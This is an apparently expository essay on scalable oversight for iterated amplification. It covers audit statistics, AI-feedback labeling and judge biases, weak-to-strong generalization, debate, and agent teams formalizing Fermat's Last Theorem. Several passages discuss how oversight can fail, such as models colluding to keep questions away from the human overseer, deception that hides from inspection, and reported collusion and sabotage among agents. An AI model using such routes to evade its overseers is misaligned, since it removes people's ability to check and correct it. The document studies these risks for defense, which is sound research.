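If H makes about 3,000 checks and finds no errors, we can be 95% confident that the error rate is below one in 1,000. Reaching the same conclusion takes about 4,700 checks if H finds one error, and about 6,300 if H finds two.

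H' needs an error rate much lower than one in 1,000 to pass the audit reliably. At one error in 3,000 decisions, it has only a 37% chance of a clean audit, and at one in 30,000, the chance is about 90%.

An audit that finds no errors may also have missed some that are concentrated in one topic. If tunnels account for 1% of decisions, about 30 of the 3,000 checks will concern tunnels. If H' gets 10% of tunnel decisions wrong, there is still a 4% chance that those 30 checks will show no error. Giving each of 20 topics the same assurance that the audit gives overall would take 3,000 checks per topic, or 60,000 in total.

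The calculation assumes that H is always right. If H makes a mistake in 1% of checks, an audit of 3,000 will produce about 30 disagreements even when H' is perfect, and someone has to recheck each one. The audit will also miss any mistakes that H and H' share.

An audit of 3,000 checks takes 50 hours at a minute per check. Auditing each of the ten rounds adds 30,000 decisions and 500 hours, about 6% of the original 8,300 hours. But if other methods have already cut H's work to 50,000 decisions, the audits increase it by 60%. If each check takes an expert an hour, the audits alone take 30,000 hours.

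## AI feedback in place of human labels

With AI feedback, a language model answers the selected queries instead of H. It reads written instructions, compares X's outputs and supplies the labels. H' can't start until it has some of H's decisions to learn from, but the language model needs only a description of what to look for, so it could label 100,000 comparisons before H has labeled any.

Labels from a judge model now cost a cent or two each. But the model tends to repeat its mistakes, so buying more of its labels doesn't remove these errors.

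### How a model supplies labels

If X has written two recommendations about the transit designs, AI feedback works like this:

1. People write a principle, such as "choose the recommendation that is more open about what could go wrong", or a rubric that gives points for several qualities.
2. The judge model reads the principle, the question and both recommendations, often reasons in writing, and picks one.
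3. Software swaps the order of the recommendations, asks again and averages the results, because many judges favor a particular position.
4. Developers train a reward model on the labels, then use it to train X as in RLHF.

Developers can also skip the reward model and have the judge score X's attempts directly during training.

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* introduced the approach in 2022 to make an assistant less harmful. A helpful assistant answered prompts meant to provoke harmful replies. It then criticized its own answers according to randomly chosen principles and rewrote them, and Anthropic trained a new model on the rewritten answers. That model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a judge model picked the less harmful one. One of the judge's principles was to prefer what a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would say.

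People still supplied a good deal:

| Human input | Amount |
|---|---|
| Principles for rewriting answers | 16 |
| Principles for comparing answers | 16 |
| Prompts meant to provoke harmful answers | 42,496 |
| Comparisons for helpfulness | 135,296 |
| Comparisons to test the trained models | 18,409 |

The researchers also wrote worked examples to show the AI judge how to label. AI feedback replaced only the harmlessness labels, which made up about a quarter of all labels for Anthropic's earlier assistant.

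Crowdworkers found the assistant trained with AI feedback less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels. But the comparison was somewhat biased toward AI feedback, because the people who supplied the human labels had rewarded evasive replies, while Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer replies that explained the assistant's objections.

Developers can also correct a flaw in the labeling instructions by rewriting a principle and running the judge again, whereas with human labels they would have to collect new ones. When too much training made the assistant preachy, Anthropic rewrote its principles to discourage overreaction, which seemed to help. Relabeling all 182,831 AI comparisons at a cent each would cost less than $2,000.

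### Google's comparison of human and AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) trained similar models, some on human labels and others on labels from PaLM 2, then Google's language model, and had people judge the results. The baseline is the same model before reinforcement learning.

| Result | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries preferred to the baseline's | 73% | 71% |
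| Helpful replies preferred to the baseline's | 64% | 63% |
| Replies rated harmless (baseline 64%) | 76% | 88% |

The small differences in the first two rows were not statistically significant. Both methods made summaries longer, which people tend to like. Correcting for length lowered the figures for summaries to 61% and 59%.

Lee and colleagues estimated that an AI label costs $0.06 and a human label $0.67. They still needed human labels to choose the AI judge's instructions, which they tested on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labeled examples per task. With the best instructions, the judge agreed with people on 78% of summary comparisons. That figure covers only pairs on which people had a strong preference, so agreement on close cases is probably lower.

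In another experiment, a smaller judge scored answers from 1 to 10 during training. People preferred the resulting summaries 60% of the time over those from a model trained with a reward model based on the same judge's labels. Direct scoring may have done better because it avoids the problem of reward models becoming outdated. That would suit amplification, although the judge then has to read every attempt.

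### What the same money buys

Google's experiment gave both methods the same examples. But AI labels are cheaper, so a developer would want to know which kind gives the better model for the same money. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on each kind of data at matched budgets.

Models generated the conversations as well as the labels. An 8-billion-parameter model played both the user and the assistant, taking on a random persona for variety, and wrote two candidate answers. A larger model then compared the answers 32 times in random order, and the majority verdict became the label. For summarization, the smaller model also wrote the posts to be summarized.

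In each case, the researchers first trained the model to imitate the preferred answers, then trained it on the comparisons. To test the trained model, a third language model judged its responses to 2,048 prompts against reference answers from human-labeled datasets. The win rate is how often the third model preferred the trained model's response.

Banerjee and colleagues estimated that a human example costs $1.30. They based this on an earlier Anthropic project in which crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful replies, which cost at least $60,000 for roughly 39,000 to 45,000 examples. A synthetic example cost $0.0102 for helpfulness and $0.0194 for summarization.

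| Budget | Human examples | Synthetic, helpfulness | Synthetic, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | Not tested | Not tested |

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data did at least as well as human data on helpfulness. Most of the improvement came in the first few hundred dollars. The best human data, from HelpSteer3, barely improved the models at these budgets, but at $13,000 it helped a great deal and beat the best synthetic result for two of the three models.

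On summarization, most of the gain from synthetic data came from the first $100 spent, and human data never matched it. With Llama, for example, the best win rate was 72% with synthetic data and 59% with human data. A small amount of human data made Qwen worse. Its win rate fell from 41% to 20% after $300 worth of examples, returned to its starting level at about $7,800, and reached only 53% at $15,600.

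| Model | Ahead on helpfulness | Ahead on summarization |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Human, at $13,000 | Synthetic |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Human, at $13,000 | Synthetic |

Price can't explain the whole gap on summarization, because training on 10,000 human examples gave worse results than training on a synthetic set that costs a few hundred dollars and is of similar size or a few times larger. One likely reason is that the models learned from the summaries as well as the labels. The human-labeled summaries came from OpenAI's 2020 project, while a much newer model wrote the synthetic ones.

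Using a language model as the final grader may also have favored synthetic data. As a check, two of the researchers judged 50 comparisons per task. On summarization, one agreed with the grader 78% of the time and the other 66%, but they agreed with each other only 60% of the time. These rates are weak evidence that the grader's choices match people's preferences, especially with so few comparisons.

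Adding more synthetic data eventually stopped helping and sometimes made results worse. At $1,000, Olmo's win rate on helpfulness fell from 87.6% to 79.4%, and the share of its answers that broke off mid-sentence rose from 5.5% to 17.5%. Banerjee and colleagues suspect that the extra data stopped adding new information because one small model had written all of it. With a stronger model, performance might peak higher.

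Human data varied widely too. Training on preferences inferred from Reddit votes made all three models worse, even after the researchers filtered the data. Votes also depend on a comment's humor and visibility, and forum comments don't read like an assistant's replies.

Varying the assumed price per human example from $1.00 to $1.60 made little difference. But some human labels are far cheaper. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, reports $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison, each of which took 10 seconds to 5 minutes. At $0.10, the 10,000 human examples would cost $1,000 instead of $13,000, and human data would beat synthetic data on helpfulness for two models within the synthetic-data budgets the researchers tested.

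AI labels could also be cheaper. The 32 votes per pair account for 98.5% of the cost of the synthetic helpfulness data. Using one vote instead would lower the cost to about a twentieth of a cent per example. A single vote matched the majority about 92% of the time, so the other 31 changed relatively few labels.

### Random and systematic errors

Random errors tend to cancel out over many labels, but systematic errors remain because they push labels in the same direction. *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback* (2025) treats human evaluation as unbiased but noisy in small samples, and AI evaluation as cheap but biased.

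Reward models can tolerate many random errors in their training labels. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), randomizing a quarter of the labels lowered average accuracy on one set of tests from 84.3% to 80.4%. But accuracy can understate the damage. In *Aligning to Illusions* (2026), randomly swapping the preferred and rejected answers in 16% of the labels for one reward model, or 33% for another, halved the average gap between the scores of better and worse answers. As the labels became noisier, the scores also depended more on answer length.

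Suppose developers want to know whether H prefers tunnels or surface lines across many pairs of similar designs, and that H is almost evenly split. A human label costs $1.30 and an AI label 1.02 cents, as in the helpfulness experiment. If the AI label is wrong at random with probability e, matching one correct human label takes about

$$\frac{1}{(1-2e)^2}$$

If AI labeling errors are random, replacing one human label takes 3.2 AI labels at an error rate of 22%, which corresponds to the 78% agreement that Lee and colleagues measured. Since AI labels are 127 times cheaper, they remain the less expensive option until the error rate reaches about 46%.

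The result is very different if the judge leans toward tunnels. Let b be the difference between the share of cases in which the judge picks tunnels and the share in which H would. With N labels, the expected squared error of the estimate is about

$$b^2 + \frac{0.25}{N}.$$

More labels reduce only the second term. With a lean of two percentage points, the terms are equal at N = 625, and 625 labels cost about $6. The typical error is then 2.8 points, and more labels cannot bring it below two.

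The next table shows how biased the AI's labels can be before human labels become better value for money, assuming that H's labels are unbiased.

| Budget | Human labels | Typical error | AI labels | Largest lean at which AI labels win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $130 | 100 | 5.0 points | 12,700 | 5.0 points |
| $1,300 | 1,000 | 1.6 points | 127,000 | 1.6 points |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | 0.5 points | 1.3 million | 0.5 points |
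| $130,000 | 100,000 | 0.16 points | 12.7 million | 0.16 points |

If all the errors go the same way, one wrong label in 200 is enough to create a bias of 0.5 percentage points. AI labels are therefore most attractive on small budgets, where human labels are too few to give a precise estimate. This fits the helpfulness results, although training a language model is much more complicated than estimating one number.

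If H slightly prefers surface lines and the judge's bias is large enough to reverse the result, more labels only make the wrong answer look more certain.

### Biases of AI judges

AI judges have a well-documented bias toward answers in a particular position. Lee and colleagues showed PaLM 2 each pair of summaries twice, once in each order. The largest version chose the same position both times in 18% of cases, and the smallest in 56%. Averaging the judgments from the two orders removes the bias, but pairs that the judge decides by position alone then provide almost no information.

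Other biases depend on the answers themselves, so swapping the order doesn't help. Judges tend to prefer long answers and answers from models similar to themselves, according to earlier work cited in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (Xia, Xia and colleagues, 2026). The preference for similar models is a particular concern in amplification if the judge is a copy of X or a closely related model.

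*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) describes tests that varied one such feature at a time. The preference models' choices differed from the majority human choice in 39.4% of the tests. On average, the features correlated at +0.36 with the choices of trained reward models and −0.12 with people's choices, so the models favored features that people slightly disliked.

Correcting one bias can make others worse. If developers stop rewarding length, training may favor flattery or confident wording instead, which *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) calls bias substitution. The paper also cites two length corrections that lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

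Asking the same judge repeatedly doesn't fix these biases either. When Lee and colleagues averaged 16 separately reasoned verdicts per pair, agreement with people fell from 78% to between 73% and 76%, depending on how much randomness they allowed in the reasoning. Averaging four verdicts gave nearly the same results.

Human labels can be systematically wrong too, as Anthropic found when crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that people who work under similar conditions can share a bias, and that a reward model will probably learn it. In its example, the bias moves a preference from an even split to 53%. A shift of that size would cancel much of the advantage of collecting thousands of human labels.

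### Correcting AI labels with a few human ones

Training on a combination of human and AI labels has worked poorly. Lee and colleagues found no improvement over human labels alone. Banerjee and colleagues spent 95% to 99% of a $13,000 budget on human data and the rest on synthetic data. Even at 99%, the $130 spent on synthetic data bought more helpfulness examples than the $12,870 spent on human data. Nearly all the mixtures did worse than the better of the two sources alone.

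Human labels are more useful for measuring errors in the AI labels. In the method of Xia and colleagues, people label a sample of the pairs that the AI judge has already labeled. The method calculates how much the training objective changes when human labels replace AI labels on that sample, then applies the same correction to the whole set. Their analysis suggests that the number of human labels needed is roughly proportional to how often the judge disagrees with people.

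One test reversed 40% of the correct preferences, then restored the correct labels for a fifth of the pairs. Ordinary training produced film reviews that beat the original model's 84% of the time. The correction raised this to 93%, close to the 96% achieved with correct labels throughout. The reversals were random, and a language model supplied the preferences in place of humans. The experiment therefore shows that the method can handle a lot of random noise, but it is little evidence of how the method handles a consistent bias, such as a judge that always prefers longer reviews.

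*DeDPO* (2026) describes a similar correction for image generators, with results that matched or exceeded training on human labels alone.

A correction of this kind is only as precise as the human sample behind it. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, show that methods that insist on removing all bias from the training signal generally have a minimum error set by the number of human labels, however many AI labels there are. They accept some bias in exchange for less noise. With unlimited AI labels, the best weight for the human correction is

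$$a = \frac{B^2}{B^2 + S/n},$$

where B is the bias of the AI labels, n is the number of human labels, and S is the noise per human label that the AI labels can't explain.

In the tunnel example, suppose B is two percentage points, n is 1,000, and the AI labels explain none of the noise, so S = 0.25. The human labels then get a weight of 0.62, and the typical error is 1.2 points, compared with 1.6 for human labels alone and 2.0 for AI labels alone. Nobody knows B in advance, so Frankel and colleagues estimate the right balance during training.

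Developers can also give each example its own weight. In *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources*, Driss, Frick and colleagues (2026) estimate how each example affects a reward model's errors on a small, trusted set of comparisons, then give the useful ones more weight. Without weighting, a reward model trained on 45,000 human labels was better than one trained on 110,000 labels from Gemini 3 Flash or one trained on both sets. With weighting, the combined set produced the best model.

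They also prove, for a simplified model, that even tiny but consistent labeling errors can leave a lasting flaw. Training on a few correct examples afterward doesn't remove the flaw, but using those examples to select training data can.

Adding more comparisons without such care helps little. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated comparisons to a smaller starting set brought almost no improvement. The developers had people verify fewer than 500,000 pairs, only a few percent of the total, and used automatic methods to curate tens of millions more. Half a million human judgments would still be as many as in the whole worked example of amplification.

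### When the judge couldn't do the task

The experiments that favor AI labels mostly involve summaries of short posts and everyday chat. A capable model can do these tasks itself, so it can usually recognize a better answer. AI labels are less reliable on harder tasks. *HRLAIF* (2024) reports that labels from GPT-3.5 were significantly less accurate on problem-solving prompts than on open-ended questions, though they cost only ¥0.32 for a prompt with nine responses, compared with about ¥150 for human labels. Current judges can solve far harder problems, but the accuracy of their labels is still limited by what they can solve.

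Amplification is meant for tasks beyond that limit. A judge that can't tell which transit design will serve the city better can still tell which recommendation is longer, more confident or more neatly organized. AI judges already overrate these features, and training by reward would teach X to produce more of them. The problem is worse if the judge is weaker than X.

Splitting the question into smaller ones could make AI feedback useful again. An AI judge that can't assess a whole transit plan may still be able to check whether a tunnel's cost estimate matches three comparable projects. Copies of the judge could make most of these small decisions, while H writes principles for weighing riders' interests against taxpayers'. But if the judge slightly favors low cost estimates, every copy will have the same bias.

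To find such a lean, developers need to compare the judge's labels with trustworthy ones. If the judge and H disagree on 20% of comparisons, measuring a lean to within about two percentage points takes roughly 2,000 comparisons labeled by both. Doing this in each of ten rounds would take 20,000 human labels, or 4% of the 500,000 decisions in the worked example. That is about 330 hours at a minute per label, but 20,000 hours if H needs an hour for each. As with audits of H', the comparison will miss any error that H and the judge share.

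## Using an earlier or weaker model as overseer with no human present

If H' can make decisions and an AI judge can supply labels, developers could try leaving H out of the later rounds, which would then need no human queries. One copy of X would read the question, ask other copies subquestions and combine their replies. Developers would train the next version of X on the results, so each version would have its predecessor as overseer. In the notation of the 2018 paper, $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ becomes $\mathrm{Amplify}^X(X)$.

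In the worked example, if H made all 50,000 decisions in the first round and then stopped, human work would total 830 hours no matter how many rounds followed. An H' that developers never refresh gives the same total. But this H' keeps the habits it learned from H, while X's way of splitting questions can change every time developers train it.

### The case for letting the human leave

Hubinger stated the case most strongly in an online discussion, expecting the human to "drop out of the process fairly quickly". On this view, the human is mostly useful at the beginning, before the model has learned to split questions properly. After that, the model can consult copies of itself.

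The handover can also be gradual. In the survey of 11 proposals, Hubinger notes that the model can replace the human in a fixed fraction of cases, or more often when it is confident, and considers this effectively the same procedure. In *A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA*, for example, each question splits into two subquestions, and a second model, the adversary, predicts how well X would answer each. The team works through the subquestion X is predicted to answer worse, while X answers the other directly. In later iterations, X also replaces H wherever confidence exceeds a set threshold.

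For H to leave completely without changing what X learns, three things have to be true:

1. By the time H leaves, X splits questions and combines answers as H would.
2. X continues to do so on questions harder than any that H worked on.
3. Small differences between X's decisions and H's don't grow from round to round.

Hubinger's prediction was about distillation by imitation. In the same discussion, Hubinger was more skeptical of training by reward, where X might find answers that fool the overseer. Hubinger also expected to rely on people to inspect the early models with interpretability tools, which partly show what a network is computing, so H could still be needed for inspection after no longer answering questions.

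### Does X decide as H would?

The first premise is plausible for the routine part of H's job. Vicuna learned to split ordinary questions about as well as GPT-3.5, and H' learned the shuffling rule from 7,000 calls. The premise is less plausible for the part that depends on H's values, because language models given hundreds of a person's answers still predicted that person's other answers poorly. For example, X may learn to ask what a tunnel costs long before it learns how much H would pay to spare a neighborhood the noise.

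The two gradual handovers differ more than Hubinger's remark suggests. If H makes a random tenth of the decisions, about a tenth of X's confident mistakes reach H, and X can learn from them. If H instead makes only the decisions X is unsure about, none of X's confident mistakes reach H.

*A Concrete Proposal for Adversarial IDA* raises a more serious version of this problem. If X and the adversary both end up with goals other than those developers trained them for, they could cooperate to make it arbitrarily unlikely that H ever sees a particular question. The proposal leaves this problem open. Sending H a random share of queries, selected in a way neither model can influence, would at least prevent them from steering every case away from H.

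### Do the decisions carry over to harder questions?

In the shuffling task, H could leave as soon as X had learned the rule for splitting shuffles, because the same rule works for 13 shuffles and 52. With the transit designs, though, later rounds may raise considerations that never came up while H was present. For example, a copy of X might point out that a new line would let a hospital close two of its sites, and X could not learn from H's decisions how to weigh that.

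X may also write a subquestion that no copy can answer, such as whether the ground under a surface line will sink within 30 years. A copy answers anyway, and the final recommendation looks the same as one built from sound answers. Someone might have to inspect the whole tree to find the bad step. H could make the same mistake, but a person who knows some geology might notice that the question couldn't be answered and try another approach.

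Even a perfect copy of H might not be good enough. H's judgment is reliable on the kinds of questions planners deal with, but a tree of copies can apply H's way of thinking to situations no planner has faced, and there is no record of how well H would do in them.

This matters for safety as well as accuracy. Hubinger hopes imitative amplification is safe mainly because its ideal limit contains only humans, whose actions developers can control. Once X fills every place in the tree, that reason holds only to the extent that X imitates humans accurately.

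### Do errors grow from round to round?

A simple model shows what the third premise requires. Let $d_r$ be the share of decisions after round r on which X departs from H in one particular direction, such as favoring low cost estimates. Each distillation adds a new departure δ. The team of copies passes on the old one multiplied by a factor g. If H still makes a random share s of the decisions, that share is free of the departure, so

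$$d_{r+1} = (1-s)\,g\,d_r + \delta.$$

The factor g is below 1 if copies catch one another's mistakes, or if the new X learns the general pattern and ignores the exceptions. It is above 1 if a bad habit reinforces itself. For example, an X that predicts low costs might stop asking about overruns, which would then give it even less reason to predict high costs.

The table gives the departure after ten rounds if δ is one percentage point and H makes every decision in the first round.

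| g | H makes no later decisions | H makes a tenth of later decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4.5 points | 3.4 points |
| 1.0 | 10 points | 6.5 points |
| 1.2 | 26 points | 14 points |

If H makes a tenth of the later decisions, that is 45,000 decisions, or 750 hours. This reduces the departure only a little if g is 0.8. If g is 1.2, it nearly halves the departure but doesn't stop it from growing. The departure levels off only when (1 − s)g is below 1, where s is H's share of the decisions, so with g = 1.2, H would have to make more than a sixth of them.

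Nobody seems to have measured g for amplification. The self-training experiments described earlier look like g above 1, since models trained on their own most common answers improved for a while and then collapsed. But those models learned from equally strong models, and experiments in which a strong model learns from a weaker one give a more hopeful result.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

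Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models as stand-ins for humans who supervise a model more capable than themselves. They trained a small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They then compared the larger model with one trained on correct answers, which they called the ceiling. Their measure is the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

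$$\frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

If the supervisor scores 60% and the ceiling is 90%, a student that scores 75% has recovered half the gap.

On language tasks such as judging sentiment or commonsense reasoning, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model. Adding a term to the training objective that rewarded confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. Presumably GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so the labels only had to indicate which task to do. In the example, recovering half the gap cuts the error rate from 40% to 25%, giving a g of about 0.6.

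On chess puzzles, a chain of supervisors worked best, with each model training a slightly stronger one. Amplification has a similar structure, with each version of X overseeing the next. But the results were particularly poor on the task most like distillation by reward, in which the student learned to predict which ChatGPT answers people prefer. No method worked consistently on all three kinds of task.

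Burns and colleagues note that their setup may be too easy in two ways. First, GPT-4 had little opportunity to learn what a small model's mistakes look like, whereas a future model will have learned human mistakes well and may imitate them easily. In amplification without H, the student may be even better at predicting its supervisor's mistakes, because developers may have produced the student by training the supervisor's network further. Second, GPT-4's pretraining text contained many examples of human-level work on these tasks, but there may be no examples of work beyond human ability.

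The small supervisors had also learned from correct answers, so the experiment started from reliable labels. Researchers needed correct answers again to measure how much of the gap the student had recovered. Developers using the method on transit plans couldn't calculate that figure.

Ye and Benton came closer to removing the outside supervisor by having a copy of the small model grade from the expert's instructions alone. Training then recovered well under half of the possible gain, and they still needed the expert's scores to decide when to stop.

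### Inspecting a stronger successor

An overseer can inspect the new model as well as supply answers for it to copy. In one version of amplification that Hubinger analyzes, the amplified model looks for deceptive or dangerous behavior in its successor every time the training target changes. The overseer is then at least as strong as any team the successor has learned to imitate. But the successor may become stronger than those teams by finding a more compact way to do what they do. Hubinger adds that hiding deception may be easier than finding it, in which case even a stronger overseer could miss it.

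Advocates of this approach assume that training improves models gradually, so that some earlier version is always close enough to oversee the current one. If developers save 1,000 versions, and inspection works up to some point and fails after it, they can find the last version where it works with about ten tests, by repeatedly halving the range. The assumption of gradual improvement could fail if a training method learned to jump straight to a much better model, as people sometimes see a solution without working toward it in small steps.

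Debate might help an overseer that is weaker than the model it oversees. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, had a strong model solve problems in logic, math and code. The strong model also acted as a critic, which could agree or disagree with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages how well a judge identifies correct solutions and how well it identifies incorrect ones, with 1 as a perfect score.

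| Task | Strong model / judge | Solution only | Solution and its author's defense | Solution and critic's opening | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.896 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.761 | 0.773 |
| Math | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.709 | 0.690 |
| Math | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.727 | 0.746 |
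| Math | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.846 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.773 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.752 | 0.739 |

Elasky and colleagues conclude that debate helps only when the judge is above a certain level of ability, which depends on the task. Judges below that level summarized the critic's arguments instead of checking them, and made elementary arithmetic mistakes when they did check. The main comparison is with a judge who hears only the author's defense. Debate improved on that baseline for gpt-oss in math, but gpt-oss did just as well when given the solution alone. Compared with giving the judge the solution alone, debate clearly helped in four of the eight rows. The gains came mostly from rejecting wrong solutions, and rebuttals after the critic's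 opening added almost nothing.

Better scores don't necessarily mean that the judges judged more carefully. With the larger Qwen pair, the judge's recall (roughly, the share of cases it got right) was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly agreed with the critic without checking, which would mean the strong model was in effect grading itself.

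The critic was free to agree with the solution, so this wasn't the adversarial form of debate. One reader objected that it was closer to a more elaborate form of grading. The experiment also involved no training, and a critic trained with rewards for persuading the judge might learn to exploit the judge's deference.

Debate between rounds of amplification helps the judge only if the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Successive versions of X may differ by only a few percent, so a critic one version newer than the judge may add little. Using a much older version as judge widens the gap, but that version may be too weak to check anything.

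### Agent teams that prove theorems

Teams of agents now split up and finish very large tasks with almost no human direction, at least in formal mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean over 11 days. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people wrote no mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the goal. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* gives examples of a researcher's instructions, such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". The agents proved about 30,300 theorems along the way. Approving each statement for one minute would have taken a mathematician about 505 hours.

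*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports that a larger team did it again in November with even less direction. The 1,000 agents finished in 28.7 hours with no researcher steering them. One agent led and 999 helped. They claimed tasks and shared notes through a database, and software sent the lead 19 reminders of the time left. They used a third as many output tokens as the first team and wrote a proof one-seventh as long.

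The second team started with a list of 60 statements, 59 of them milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the definitions those statements used, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. Someone had therefore already made the top-level split, but the agents still had to break each milestone into provable pieces, which was most of the splitting.

Lean makes this possible by checking every proof. If an agent splits a theorem badly, the team loses time, but a false result can't get into the final proof. That removes most of the danger in the third premise, because errors in one part can't build up in the parts that depend on it.

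Lean doesn't show whether an unproved statement is false or merely difficult, so the agents had to judge that themselves. Other agents usually checked a statement before anyone worked on it, and they caught several false ones early. On the fourth day, an agent reviewed a lemma that another had estimated would take days, and found that the proof relied on a theorem the team expected to take months. X would need this kind of judgment to split questions without H. Here, copies of one model corrected one another fairly well.

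People were still responsible for what the proof was about. A flawless proof is no use if a definition doesn't mean what it should, so Anthropic used a program to confirm that the final statement matched the one in Lean's main library. This check works for a famous theorem that already has an agreed statement. In a smaller project from March 2026, listed on the Lean package index Reservoir, a mathematician guided the strategy and checked the definitions for a theorem in plasma physics. It took 229 human prompts and over 27,200 AI turns, or about one prompt for every 119 turns.

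Someone also has to maintain the checker. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a bug that let Lean accept a bogus proof a few lines long. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1 and is fixed in a later one. The August proof had also passed two independent external checkers, a good precaution when no person reads its 13 million lines.

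These runs provide little evidence about distillation, because nobody trained a new model on the team's work and repeated the process. They also depended on how people organized the agents. Claude's early attempts at the theorem failed because the agents lost track of the project. The agents succeeded only after moving to a platform with a shared graph of what remained to be proved.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work well together when they treat one another as tools, with a clear request and a clear reply. They do worse as long-lived peers with their own goals and no hierarchy. Amplification mostly needs the first kind of cooperation, since a copy of X receives one question and returns one answer. But the paper also reports collusion and sabotage among Claude agents, and notes that quirks harmless in one agent might compound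 across many. If copies of X are also meant to check one another, collusion would defeat the check.

The transit designs have no equivalent of Lean to check them. A thousand agents could split up the question, estimate every cost and agree on a recommendation, but only more copies of the same model would judge their work.

### Paying the human who stays to check

Developers might therefore let X make every decision but keep H to check a random sample, as in the audits described earlier. But H will rarely find anything wrong. If X errs once in 1,000 decisions, H could approve everything without reading it and still be right 99.9% of the time.

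Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, analyze this problem for workers who see an AI system's answer before giving their own. The system is wrong with probability p. A worker who makes an effort e, from 0 to 1, notices an error with probability q(e), so the final answer is correct with probability

$$1 - p(1 - q(e)).$$

When p is tiny, effort hardly changes this number, and so it hardly changes any payment based on it.

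To put prices on this, take the paper's simplest case, where q(e) = e and effort costs the worker e²/2, here in dollars. An effort of 0.8 then costs 32 cents, about a minute's pay at $20 an hour. If the worker gets a reward R for each correct answer, the expected benefit is

$$R(1 - p + pe) - \frac{e^2}{2},$$

which is highest when e = Rp. Getting an effort of 0.8 requires a reward of 0.8/p. That is $80 per answer when the AI system is wrong once in 100 cases and $800 when it is wrong once in 1,000.

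A different payment rule, such as a large bonus paid only for a perfect record, might cost less. But Yin and colleagues prove that no rule based only on accuracy avoids the problem. For workers who care only about their average pay, the required payment grows at least in proportion to log(1/p), so it still rises without limit as the AI system improves, though perhaps much more slowly.

Their remedy is to plant errors. In a random share ρ of tasks, the developers show the worker an answer they know to be wrong, and pay a bonus b if the worker corrects it. The worker can't tell which tasks these are without checking. In the simple case, the best effort is now

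$$e = \rho b,$$

which doesn't depend on p. With errors planted in 5% of tasks, a bonus of $16 produces an effort of 0.8. Workers earn it on 4% of tasks, so the average cost is 64 cents per task. Planting errors in 10% of tasks with a bonus of $8 costs the same.

For an audit of 3,000 decisions by an X that errs once in 1,000, the simple reward for accuracy would cost about $2.4 million. With planted errors, the bonuses come to about $2,000, and the audit needs about 158 extra tasks to make up for the planted ones. Neither figure includes base pay, and the second also excludes the work of preparing the errors.

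Yin and colleagues also combined planted errors with active selection of the cases to label. For the same precision, their method cost about 80% less than the alternatives when estimating an average from a political survey, and about 70% less on protein data. The experiments used real data but simulated workers, with a formula determining how much effort each made for a given payment. Real workers may be more conscientious than the simulated ones, or take longer to notice that checking earns them more.

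H would also avoid rubber-stamping by deciding each case before seeing X's answer, but this takes more effort per case, and H might be tempted to ask another AI system. The method also doesn't work when H has to check a long recommendation that H couldn't have written.

Planted errors have to resemble real ones. Developers can alter a correct answer or reuse a mistake that someone caught earlier. They can easily remove the safety work from a tunnel estimate, but planting a subtle misjudgment about what riders and taxpayers owe each other is much harder because it requires knowing the right judgment. Past mistakes look natural, but they include only the kinds that people have already learned to recognize.

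Planted errors also measure how closely H is reading. If H catches 80% of them, a clean audit needs about 3,700 checks instead of 3,000 to support the same conclusion, provided X's real mistakes are no harder to spot than the planted ones.

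## How few judgments could suffice in theory

Random audits take thousands of checks because nobody knows where the errors are. If someone could point H to an error, one check would be enough. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes debate as a way to do this. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which one wins. Developers train both models to win, in the hope that honest arguments beat dishonest ones.

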